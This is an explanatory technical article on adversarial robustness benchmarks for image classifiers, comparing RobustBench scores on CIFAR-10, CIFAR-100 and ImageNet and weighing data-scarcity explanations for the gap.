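# Why robust accuracy is lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10

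## What robust accuracy measures and how the datasets differ

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Its usual score is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them, within a fixed limit, in whatever way is most likely to cause a mistake. An altered image that causes a mistake is called an adversarial example. Researchers have spent about a decade training networks to withstand such changes. They have reported most of their progress on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, where the best models now have a robust accuracy above 70%. The best scores are well below that on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on ImageNet, which has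 a thousand classes and much larger pictures, and researchers disagree about why.

### The attack budget

For a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A 32×32 colour picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, a red, a green and a blue value at each point, and each value runs from 0 to 255. Write $x$ for that list, $y$ for the correct class and $\delta$ for a list of changes of the same length. The classifier $f$ computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call $\delta$ a successful adversarial perturbation when

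$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. In most of this literature $\Delta$ holds every change up to some size $\varepsilon$, the attack budget. Size needs a measure, and two are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore means that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255, although all 3,072 of them may move that far at once. The field has settled on budgets small enough that a person should still give the picture the same label.

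Networks with ordinary training fail this test completely. On the RobustBench lists, two such networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, have clean accuracies of 94.78% and 76.52%, but both have a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

### Adversarial training and PGD

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training: at every stage of training, one alters the images so as to make the current network fail, and then trains on the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single problem, with a maximum inside a minimum. The maximum is the worst-case loss on one image:

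$$L_{\text{worst}}(x, y) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The minimum is taken over the average of this loss across the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of images and labels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{\text{worst}}(x, y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $S$ the set of allowed changes (the $\Delta$ above), and $L$ the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, a search for weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

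Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step of PGD is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

For example, a colour value might be 100 in the original image, with a budget of 8 and a step size $\alpha$ of 2. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, such as 103. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. If that direction is upwards for this value, the sign function keeps the direction but discards the gradient's size, so the value moves by the full step to 105. The next step takes it to 107. The one after that would take it to 109, which is outside the budget, so the projection $\Pi$ returns it to 108, the nearest permitted value. If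 the gradient later changes sign, the value moves back down.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 at a budget of 8. An ordinary training step then updates the weights on the altered images. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this step lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments. Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so seven-step training takes roughly eight times as much compute per image as ordinary training.

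### AutoAttack

The reliability of a robust accuracy figure depends on the attack used to measure it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy, but 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Computing the exact robust accuracy is generally infeasible, and Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. Every published number is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower.

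Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, after restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and finding that the final losses clustered tightly. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network, but not for many later defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of the problem to two features of PGD as people usually ran it: the fixed step size, which can be chosen badly, and the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing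 any of its decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size, starting at $2\varepsilon$ and halving it when progress stalls, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, which steers each image towards a chosen wrong class;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary into a chosen wrong class;
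- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and may query the network 5,000 times.

The first three run for 100 iterations each. In its basic form, and for an image that the network still classifies correctly, the new loss is

$$-\,\frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_3},$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the network's highest, second-highest and third-highest scores, and $s_1$ belongs to the correct class. The loss rises towards zero as the runner-up catches up with the correct class. Because a constant multiplier cancels between top and bottom, rescaling the scores no longer hides anything. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

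A single attack can greatly overstate robust accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, the cross-entropy attack alone left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, and the four attacks together left 40.22%. Croce and Hein ran all four attacks on 49 published models and got lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Accuracy also dropped on the harder datasets, from 33.5% to 28.42% and from 28.1% to 18.95% for two CIFAR-100 models, and from 33.38% to 27.6% for an ImageNet model. Comparisons between datasets that use older PGD figures are unreliable because the overstatement varies so much from model to model.

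AutoAttack's second and third attacks each target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein fixed the number at nine because the untargeted version of FAB needs more computation as the number of classes grows. If this limit makes AutoAttack slightly weaker on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, published scores slightly overstate robust accuracy there, and the true gap to CIFAR-10 is wider than reported.

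### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack. It admits only models whose outputs generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, that contain no randomness, and that do not solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained weights with the organisers, who rerun the evaluation. An entry without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

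The organisers also check for cases in which AutoAttack is too weak. The software raises a warning if the gradient-free Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because an attack without gradients should not beat attacks that use them. This warning would have appeared for a model whose makers had claimed 52.4%. AutoAttack gave it 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered that to 7.40%. If an outside evaluation finds a lower figure than AutoAttack, the leaderboard lists that too. The scores vary little by chance, with a standard deviation below 0.02 points over four random seeds.

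*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 robust models on the leaderboard, of which 98 are on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity track, 20 on a CIFAR-10 L2 track with a budget of 0.5, 38 on CIFAR-100 and 30 on ImageNet. This imbalance is a reason for caution, because far more people have tuned their methods on CIFAR-10 than on anything else.

Robust accuracy also depends on clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, because an image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack cannot count as robust. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the retention, the share of correctly classified images that the classifier still gets right under attack. In Croce and Hein's test, the model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a retention of 51%.

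### The datasets

According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, both CIFAR sets are labelled subsets of a larger collection called 80 million tiny images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 for each of its ten classes, and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same totals but only 500 training images per class, according to the University of Central Florida's *CIFAR-10 & CIFAR-100*. ImageNet is the collection behind a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010, and Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how they made it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version with 200 classes and images shrunk to 64×64. It has 500 training images per class, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset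 Card for tiny-imagenet*.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Image size | Input dimension | Standard L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 8/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 64×64 | 12,288 | no RobustBench track |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,300 | usually 224×224 | 150,528 | 4/255 |

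The last column matters most for comparing scores. An attacker on ImageNet may change each colour value only half as much as an attacker on CIFAR-10, and halving this budget can greatly change the score. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 model at both settings. Its clean accuracy was 91% each time, but its robust accuracy was 9.92% at 8/255 and 47.97% at 4/255. That model belongs to a different family of defences, and a network adversarially trained at 8/255 would probably gain less. Still, a score of 50% on ImageNet does not indicate the same robustness as a score of 50% on CIFAR-10.

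The ImageNet scores also come from fewer images. A single AutoAttack run on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network took 11.8 hours on one GPU, so Croce and colleagues judged it infeasible to use all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and fixed a random sample of 5,000. At a score near 60%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. This is small compared with the gaps between datasets, but it can exceed the gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. On the RobustBench package page, the top two ImageNet entries differ by 0.12 points, or six images. ImageNet models may also take images at different resolutions, but all are attacked with the same 4/255 perturbation limit. Croce and colleagues treat resolution as a design choice, like the choice of network, and acknowledge that the attacks are therefore not fully comparable between models.

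CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in three properties of the data as well as in the perturbation budget. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, about a quarter as many training images per class, and 49 times as many colour values per image. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and budget as CIFAR-10, but ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class. Comparing leaderboard scores cannot separate the effects of these differences, which is why the cause of the lower robust accuracy is in dispute.

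Researchers currently offer four explanations for the lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The training sets may have too few images per class for a network to learn features that survive an attack. The classes may be so numerous and similar that a small change to an image can change the predicted class. Larger images may give the attacker more values to alter, so the same budget per value does more damage. Or the harder datasets may need bigger networks and longer adversarial training than researchers have so far been able to afford.

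## The scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet compared

In July 2026 Bunzel tabulated the leading RobustBench model for each dataset. The CIFAR-10 leader has a clean accuracy of 93.60% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The CIFAR-100 leader has 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy, and the ImageNet leader has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is 30.5 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and 13.2 points lower on ImageNet. All three robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack and are two to three points too high, because a stronger attack lowers them.

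### The current records

The three leaders all use an operation described in *MeanSparse* (2024). It is added to a finished robust network and sets internal values close to their average to exactly that average. The operation is flat around the average, so gradients there give an attacker little information. An attacker can get around this by substituting a smooth operation when computing the gradient. Under this attack, according to RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 leader's robust accuracy falls to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without the operation. The CIFAR-100 leader falls to 42.25%, also below its original network. The package page of Croce and colleagues lists the ImageNet model at 58.92%, behind two other models.

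Bunzel also notes that the newest RobustBench entry dates from 2024, so the leaderboard misses later work. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack, well above any score on the leaderboard.

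| Dataset | Leader in Bunzel's table (clean / AutoAttack) | Same model, lowest known score | Best RobustBench entry (clean / robust) | Best result found off the list (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.60 / 75.28 | 73.10 | 93.68 / 73.71 | 95.76 / 74.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.13 / 44.78 | 42.25 | 75.22 / 42.66 | 82.45 / 44.07 |
| ImageNet | 78.80 / 62.12 | 58.92 | 78.62 / 59.68 | 71.0 robust |

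The scores in the last column are less certain than those in the column before it, because Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves and the RobustBench organisers have not rerun their models. Their network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and learns how the patches relate. They trained the CIFAR-10 version for 10,000 epochs. They report an improvement of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10, but over an older leader at 71.07%. Over the current best entry, the improvement is 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100.

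ImageNet scores also depend on which test images are used. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), Swin-L, a large vision transformer from 2023, had 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on a random sample of 1,000 validation images. Croce and colleagues list the same network at 78.92% and 59.56% on their own 5,000 images. With 1,000 images the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the 2.7-point difference in robust accuracy could be chance. That difference is also far larger than the gap between the top two ImageNet entries.

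Much of the newer work does not try to beat these records. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), for example, reports 26.09% on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-18, a small network that many groups use to compare training methods with little compute. That is 2 points above the best of the four older methods tested and 18 points below the figure of Wu and colleagues. A method that helps a small network may not help a large one, so such results are weak evidence of how high robust accuracy can go.

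### The best scores since 2019

The table below gives the clean / robust accuracy of the most robust entry that RobustBench dates to each year. Where an outside attack lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did, the table uses the lowest known score.

| Year | CIFAR-10 (8/255) | CIFAR-100 (8/255) | ImageNet (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 89.69 / 59.53 | 59.23 / 28.42 | 62.56 / 29.22 |
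| 2020 | 91.10 / 65.87 | 69.15 / 36.88 | 68.46 / 38.14 |
| 2021 | 92.23 / 66.56 | 63.56 / 34.64 | no entry |
| 2022 | 91.58 / 65.79 | 70.76 / 35.08 | 73.76 / 47.60 |
| 2023 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 75.22 / 42.66 | 78.62 / 59.68 |
| 2024 | 93.68 / 73.71 | 75.13 / 42.25 | 78.80 / 58.92 |

Both CIFAR records barely changed between 2020 and 2022. They jumped in 2023, when entries trained on tens of millions of synthetic images from a generative model reached the top. The ImageNet list had no new entry in 2021, but its record then rose 21.5 points in two years. The CIFAR-10 record rose again in 2024 with a network trained on 300 million synthetic images, but the paper behind it has no entry on the CIFAR-100 list. Some of the recent widening of the gap between the two CIFAR records may therefore come from researchers putting more effort into CIFAR-10.

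Whether CIFAR-100 has fallen behind depends on how one counts. The next table compares the 2019 row with the best entry to date.

| Change from 2019 to the best entry | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in robust accuracy, points | 14.2 | 14.2 | 30.5 |
| Share of remaining error removed | 35% | 20% | 43% |
| Gain in clean accuracy, points | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Retention | 66% → 79% | 48% → 57% | 47% → 76% |

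Robust accuracy has risen by exactly the same number of percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As a share of the original distance to 100%, the gain is over a third on CIFAR-10 and a fifth on CIFAR-100. Bunzel writes that progress on CIFAR-100 "has been much slower", which is right for the shares but wrong for the points. The share calculation is based on 100% being attainable. If 100% is replaced by the best accuracy that Bunzel lists for any ordinary model (99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet), the shares are 35%, 21% and 49%, and CIFAR-100 is still last.

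The large ImageNet gain is partly due to a weak starting point. Its 2019 entry is a ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, from a general-purpose software library, while the CIFAR-10 entry for that year had already benefited from extra unlabelled images. The same library's ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 scored 49.25%. Measured from that score, CIFAR-10 has gained 24.5 points and removed 48% of its remaining error, which makes its improvement about equal to ImageNet's. No similar adjustment brings CIFAR-100 level with them, and its 2019 entry was already a strong starting point because it used pretraining (a first round of training on another dataset).

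The last two rows of the table show that CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had nearly the same clean accuracy, robust accuracy and retention at the start of 2019. Clean accuracy has since risen by 16 points on both, but retention has risen by 29 points on ImageNet and only 9 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 models have become much better at recognising unaltered images, but have improved far less at keeping those answers under attack.

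### Clean accuracy and retention

The gap between two datasets can be split in the same way. Write $R$ for robust accuracy, $C$ for clean accuracy and $\rho$ for retention, so that $R = C\rho$. For datasets $a$ and $b$,

$$R_a - R_b = \rho_a\,(C_a - C_b) + C_b\,(\rho_a - \rho_b).$$

The first term is the part of the gap due to lower clean accuracy, and the second is the part due to lower retention.

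The best entries have retentions of 78.7% on CIFAR-10, 56.7% on CIFAR-100 and 75.9% on ImageNet. (Bunzel's uncorrected figures are 80%, 60% and 79%.) If the CIFAR-100 model kept its clean accuracy of 75.22% but had the CIFAR-10 model's retention, its robust accuracy would be 59.2% instead of 42.7%. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for 14.5 points of the 31-point gap to CIFAR-10, and lower retention accounts for the other 16.5.

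The same calculation for ImageNet gives a very different split. With CIFAR-10's retention, the ImageNet leader would score 61.9% instead of 59.7%, so clean accuracy accounts for 11.9 of the 14 points and retention for only 2.2. But the attacker on ImageNet can change each colour value by only half as much, so this small difference in retention doesn't show that ImageNet models resist attacks as well as CIFAR-10 models do.

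The even split for CIFAR-100 is less solid than it looks, because the formula has a second, equally valid version. One can weight the difference in clean accuracy by CIFAR-100's retention instead of CIFAR-10's:

$$R_a - R_b = \rho_b\,(C_a - C_b) + C_a\,(\rho_a - \rho_b).$$

In this version, lower clean accuracy accounts for 10.5 points of the CIFAR-100 gap and lower retention for 20.6. Neither version is the correct one, so lower clean accuracy explains somewhere between a third and a half of that gap. For ImageNet the choice hardly matters, because clean accuracy explains 81% of the gap in one version and 84% in the other.

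In newer models, lower retention explains more of the gap in robust accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The transformer of Wu and colleagues has 82.45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 7 points above the best listed entry, but only 1.4 points more robust accuracy. It retains 53% of its clean accuracy under attack, while their CIFAR-10 model retains 78%. For these two models, lower retention accounts for between two thirds and three quarters of the gap.

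Some more extreme RobustBench entries combine a robust network with an ordinary one to recover clean accuracy. One such combination has 85.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 10 points above the leader, and 38.72% robust accuracy, 4 points below it. The "would score 59.2%" sum above is therefore only arithmetic and not a forecast, because raising clean accuracy does not raise robust accuracy proportionally. This is roughly what one would expect, since a network tends to be least sure of the images it has only just learned to classify, and those are the easiest to push over the decision boundary.

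### The cost of adversarial training on unaltered images

Clean accuracy in these models is itself partly a product of the defence. Adversarial training usually makes a network worse on unaltered images, and the purpose of VanillaBench was to measure by how much. For each robust model Bunzel looked up the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same or a similar design, and subtracted it:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = a_{\text{robust}} - a_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

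Under the L-infinity budgets, the defence lowers accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On the CIFAR-10 L2 track, the average drop is 3.5 points. If these averages are right, the L-infinity drop on CIFAR-100 is more than twice the drop on either of the other two datasets.

The scores need correcting before anyone relies on them. Bunzel found matches for 184 of the 186 models, but for 94 of them he used a related design because the model's own design had no published ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, 28 of the 38 models have such approximate matches. The most common robust design at the top of the CIFAR lists is WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network with 70 layers, each 16 times the standard width. Bunzel replaced it with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an ordinary accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10.

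Bunzel appears to have used the same 95.34% in the CIFAR-100 comparison. The paper puts the CIFAR-100 leader, at 75.13% accuracy, 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart, and the two numbers add up to exactly 95.34%. The largest drop given for any CIFAR-100 model, 34.48 points, also adds up to 95.34% with the 60.86% accuracy of the least accurate WideResNet-70-16 on the list. No ordinary network of this kind comes near 95% on CIFAR-100. WideResNet-28-10, for which Bunzel has a true CIFAR-100 figure, reaches 80.75%. Using that figure for the six entries that are single WideResNet-70-16 models would lower the average drop from 17.5 to about 15.2 points. Bunzel's separate average over the ten exact matches, 14.0 points, does not have this problem.

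The ImageNet average has a smaller error in the other direction. Bunzel counts 30 robust models and gives their mean clean accuracy as 73.12%. The package page of Croce and colleagues lists only 29 robust ImageNet models, with a mean of 73.01%. Its thirtieth row is an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust accuracy of zero, and including it raises the mean to 73.12%. This undefended network is probably also the one ImageNet model that Bunzel found to be better than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points. Without it, the average accuracy loss on ImageNet would be about 8.8 points. Bunzel's tables count all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, which is generous because several of the models have a redesigned first stage and one combines two different networks.

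Several of Bunzel's figure captions cannot be right either. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. Another gives a range of 79% to 95% for clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the leading model has 75.13%. Apart from the faults above, the tables agree with RobustBench wherever the two can be compared, so the tables are a better source than the captions.

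The paper also claims that 29 of the 30 ImageNet models use no additional training data, which would make ImageNet the cleanest of the comparisons, but this depends on what counts as data. RobustBench marks entries that use extra real images because, as Croce and colleagues explain, such images give a clear advantage. It does not mark entries that use synthetic images, so the CIFAR-10 leader counts as having no extra data despite its 300 million synthetic images. The mark is also a poor guide to pretraining. The top ImageNet entry comes from a paper on masked image modelling, a form of pretraining in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images, and adversarial training on ImageNet commonly starts from strong pretrained weights. A network pretrained only on ImageNet has had no extra images, but one whose starting weights came from a larger collection has, whether or not its entry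 is marked.

The ordinary models have the same problem. Bunzel lists 91.00% as the best ImageNet accuracy among models without extra data, the same as the best among all models. That score is from CoCa, an image-and-text model pretrained on far more than ImageNet. The filter that Bunzel took from the website Papers with Code evidently failed to exclude it.

A check that needs no matching compares the ten most robust models on each dataset with the median ordinary model on the same dataset, whatever its design. The robust models' clean accuracy is 5.1 points lower on CIFAR-10, 15.1 on CIFAR-100 and 4.6 on ImageNet. The comparison is crude, but CIFAR-100 again stands out by a similar amount. Adversarial training seems to lower clean accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR-10, 14 or 15 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet.

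WideResNet-28-10 allows a cleaner comparison because people have trained it both ordinarily and for robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Bunzel gives exact figures for the ordinary versions, and RobustBench lists robust versions trained by the same method on both datasets.

| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 96.00 | 80.75 | 15.3 |
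| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 92.44 | 72.58 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 67.31 | 38.77 | 28.5 |

More than half of the 28.5-point gap in robust accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 already exists between ordinarily trained models on clean images. Adversarial training adds 4.6 points, because it lowers clean accuracy by 8.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on CIFAR-10. The attack adds the last 8.7. Counting points lost at each stage gives more weight to the ordinary difficulty of CIFAR-100 than the retention calculation does. The attack removes 47% of the correct answers on CIFAR-100 and 27% on CIFAR-10, but there are fewer correct answers to remove on CIFAR-100. The robust models, unlike the ordinary ones, were also trained on synthetic images, 20 million for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100. Synthetic images tend to raise clean accuracy too, so adversarial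 training probably lowers it by more than the table suggests on both datasets.

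## The case that there is too little data for each class

The most direct explanation for the gap in robust accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is that CIFAR-100 has too few images per class for adversarial training, 500 compared with CIFAR-10's 5,000. But 500 images per class are enough for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 to reach 80.75% clean accuracy, so there must also be a reason why robustness takes more data than clean accuracy.

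### Why robustness can need more data than clean accuracy

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found such a reason in an artificial problem with two classes. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a list $x$ of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g.$$

The positive class is centred at $\mu$ and the negative class at $-\mu$. The vector $g$ is standard normal noise, new for every example, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The length of $\mu$ is $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry of $\mu$ is about 1 in size. The value of $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, and $d^{1/4}$ is 7.4 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, so the noise in any single entry can be several times larger than the signal.

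One labelled example is still enough to classify new examples with 99% accuracy if $\sigma$ is a small enough multiple of $d^{1/4}$. The classifier sets its weights to $w = yx$, where $x$ is the labelled example and $y$ is its label, and predicts the class of a new example $x'$ from the sign of $\sum_i w_i x'_i$. Each of the $d$ coordinates adds a little evidence about the class, for a total of about $d$. The noise adds up to only about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$ because random errors partly cancel, so it stays well below $d$.

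An attacker who may change each number by $\varepsilon$ can remove that cancellation. The best attack moves every number against the sign of its own weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If the classifier averages $n$ examples, each weight is the true entry of $\mu$ plus an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With few examples the weights are mostly error. On a random new example these errors do little harm, but the attacker can exploit all of them at once. The classifier survives roughly when the evidence exceeds the damage:

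$$d > \varepsilon\, d\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/4. They also proved that with fewer than a different constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no learning method does noticeably better than guessing.

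The proof of the second result starts from the learner's best estimate of $\mu$ after seeing the $n$ examples, a vector $z$. As far as the learner can know, new positive examples will be scattered around $z$, and new negative ones around $-z$ with the same spread. When $n$ is small, every entry of $z$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so the attacker can subtract $z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. The two classes then look identical to the learner.

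The value of $\sqrt d$ is about 55 for a CIFAR image and 388 for an ImageNet image. These values don't estimate how many photographs a network needs, because the constants are unknown and photographs are not drawn from Gaussian distributions. In the model, the number of examples required depends on the input dimension and the perturbation budget, which are the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If a network has to learn each class's pattern to about the same precision, it needs about as many images per class on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many. This is an extrapolation, because Schmidt and colleagues did not analyse more than two classes.

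The size of the effect also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second artificial problem in which every number is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs far more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each number to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to become robust. A rounding layer greatly reduced the amount of data needed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose images are nearly black and white, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

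In their experiments on real images, an adversarially trained network classified the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on the test set was only 47% under PGD. The network was evidently large enough to resist attacks on images it had seen. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 labelled digits from photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

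### What unlabelled images can add

If the shortage is of images, the extra ones may not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this for the same two-class Gaussian problem in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They set the noise so that $n_0$ labelled examples give reasonable clean accuracy. Robust accuracy of 99.9% then takes about $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many labelled examples. Self-training instead uses the $n_0$ labelled examples to train a first classifier, which labels a large unlabelled set, and then averages the result. By their bounds, this takes 72 times as many images as the fully labelled approach, but that factor does not grow with $d$, and the number of labels stays at $n_0$. Many of the guessed labels are wrong, but they only have to be right somewhat more often than wrong, because averaging then preserves the signal while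 the noise shrinks towards zero.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, reached a similar result independently. They split the robust error into the ordinary error and a stability term, which measures how much the prediction changes under attack. Only the ordinary error depends on the correct label. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, has the same structure. Its loss is

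$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \beta\,\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

where the first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image, the second measures how far an attack can shift the network's output probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The label $y$ appears only in the first term.

Carmon and colleagues then tried this on CIFAR-10. They used a classifier to pick 500,000 suitable images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, and trained with TRADES on the real and added images. Robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack rose from 55.4% to 62.5%. This network is the 2019 CIFAR-10 record in the table of yearly scores. With only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels and the 500,000 unlabelled images, they still got higher robust accuracy than a network trained on all 50,000 labelled images. On SVHN, at a budget of 4/255, 531,000 extra images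 raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% without labels and to 86.4% with them.

A fifth of the added CIFAR-10 images gave about half the gain, although Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems made this trend of diminishing returns hard to measure. In theory, more data does not always help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which more training data lowers a robust model's accuracy on unaltered images, and cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

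### Robust overfitting

When an adversarially trained network has too little data, the effect is visible during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the network's robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then declines, while the loss on training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. Large networks rarely overfit this way in ordinary training, where the usual practice is to train for as long as possible.

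The table converts their error rates under PGD into accuracies.

| Dataset (L-infinity budget) | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training | Points lost | Share of the best lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (8/255) | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 24% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 61% |

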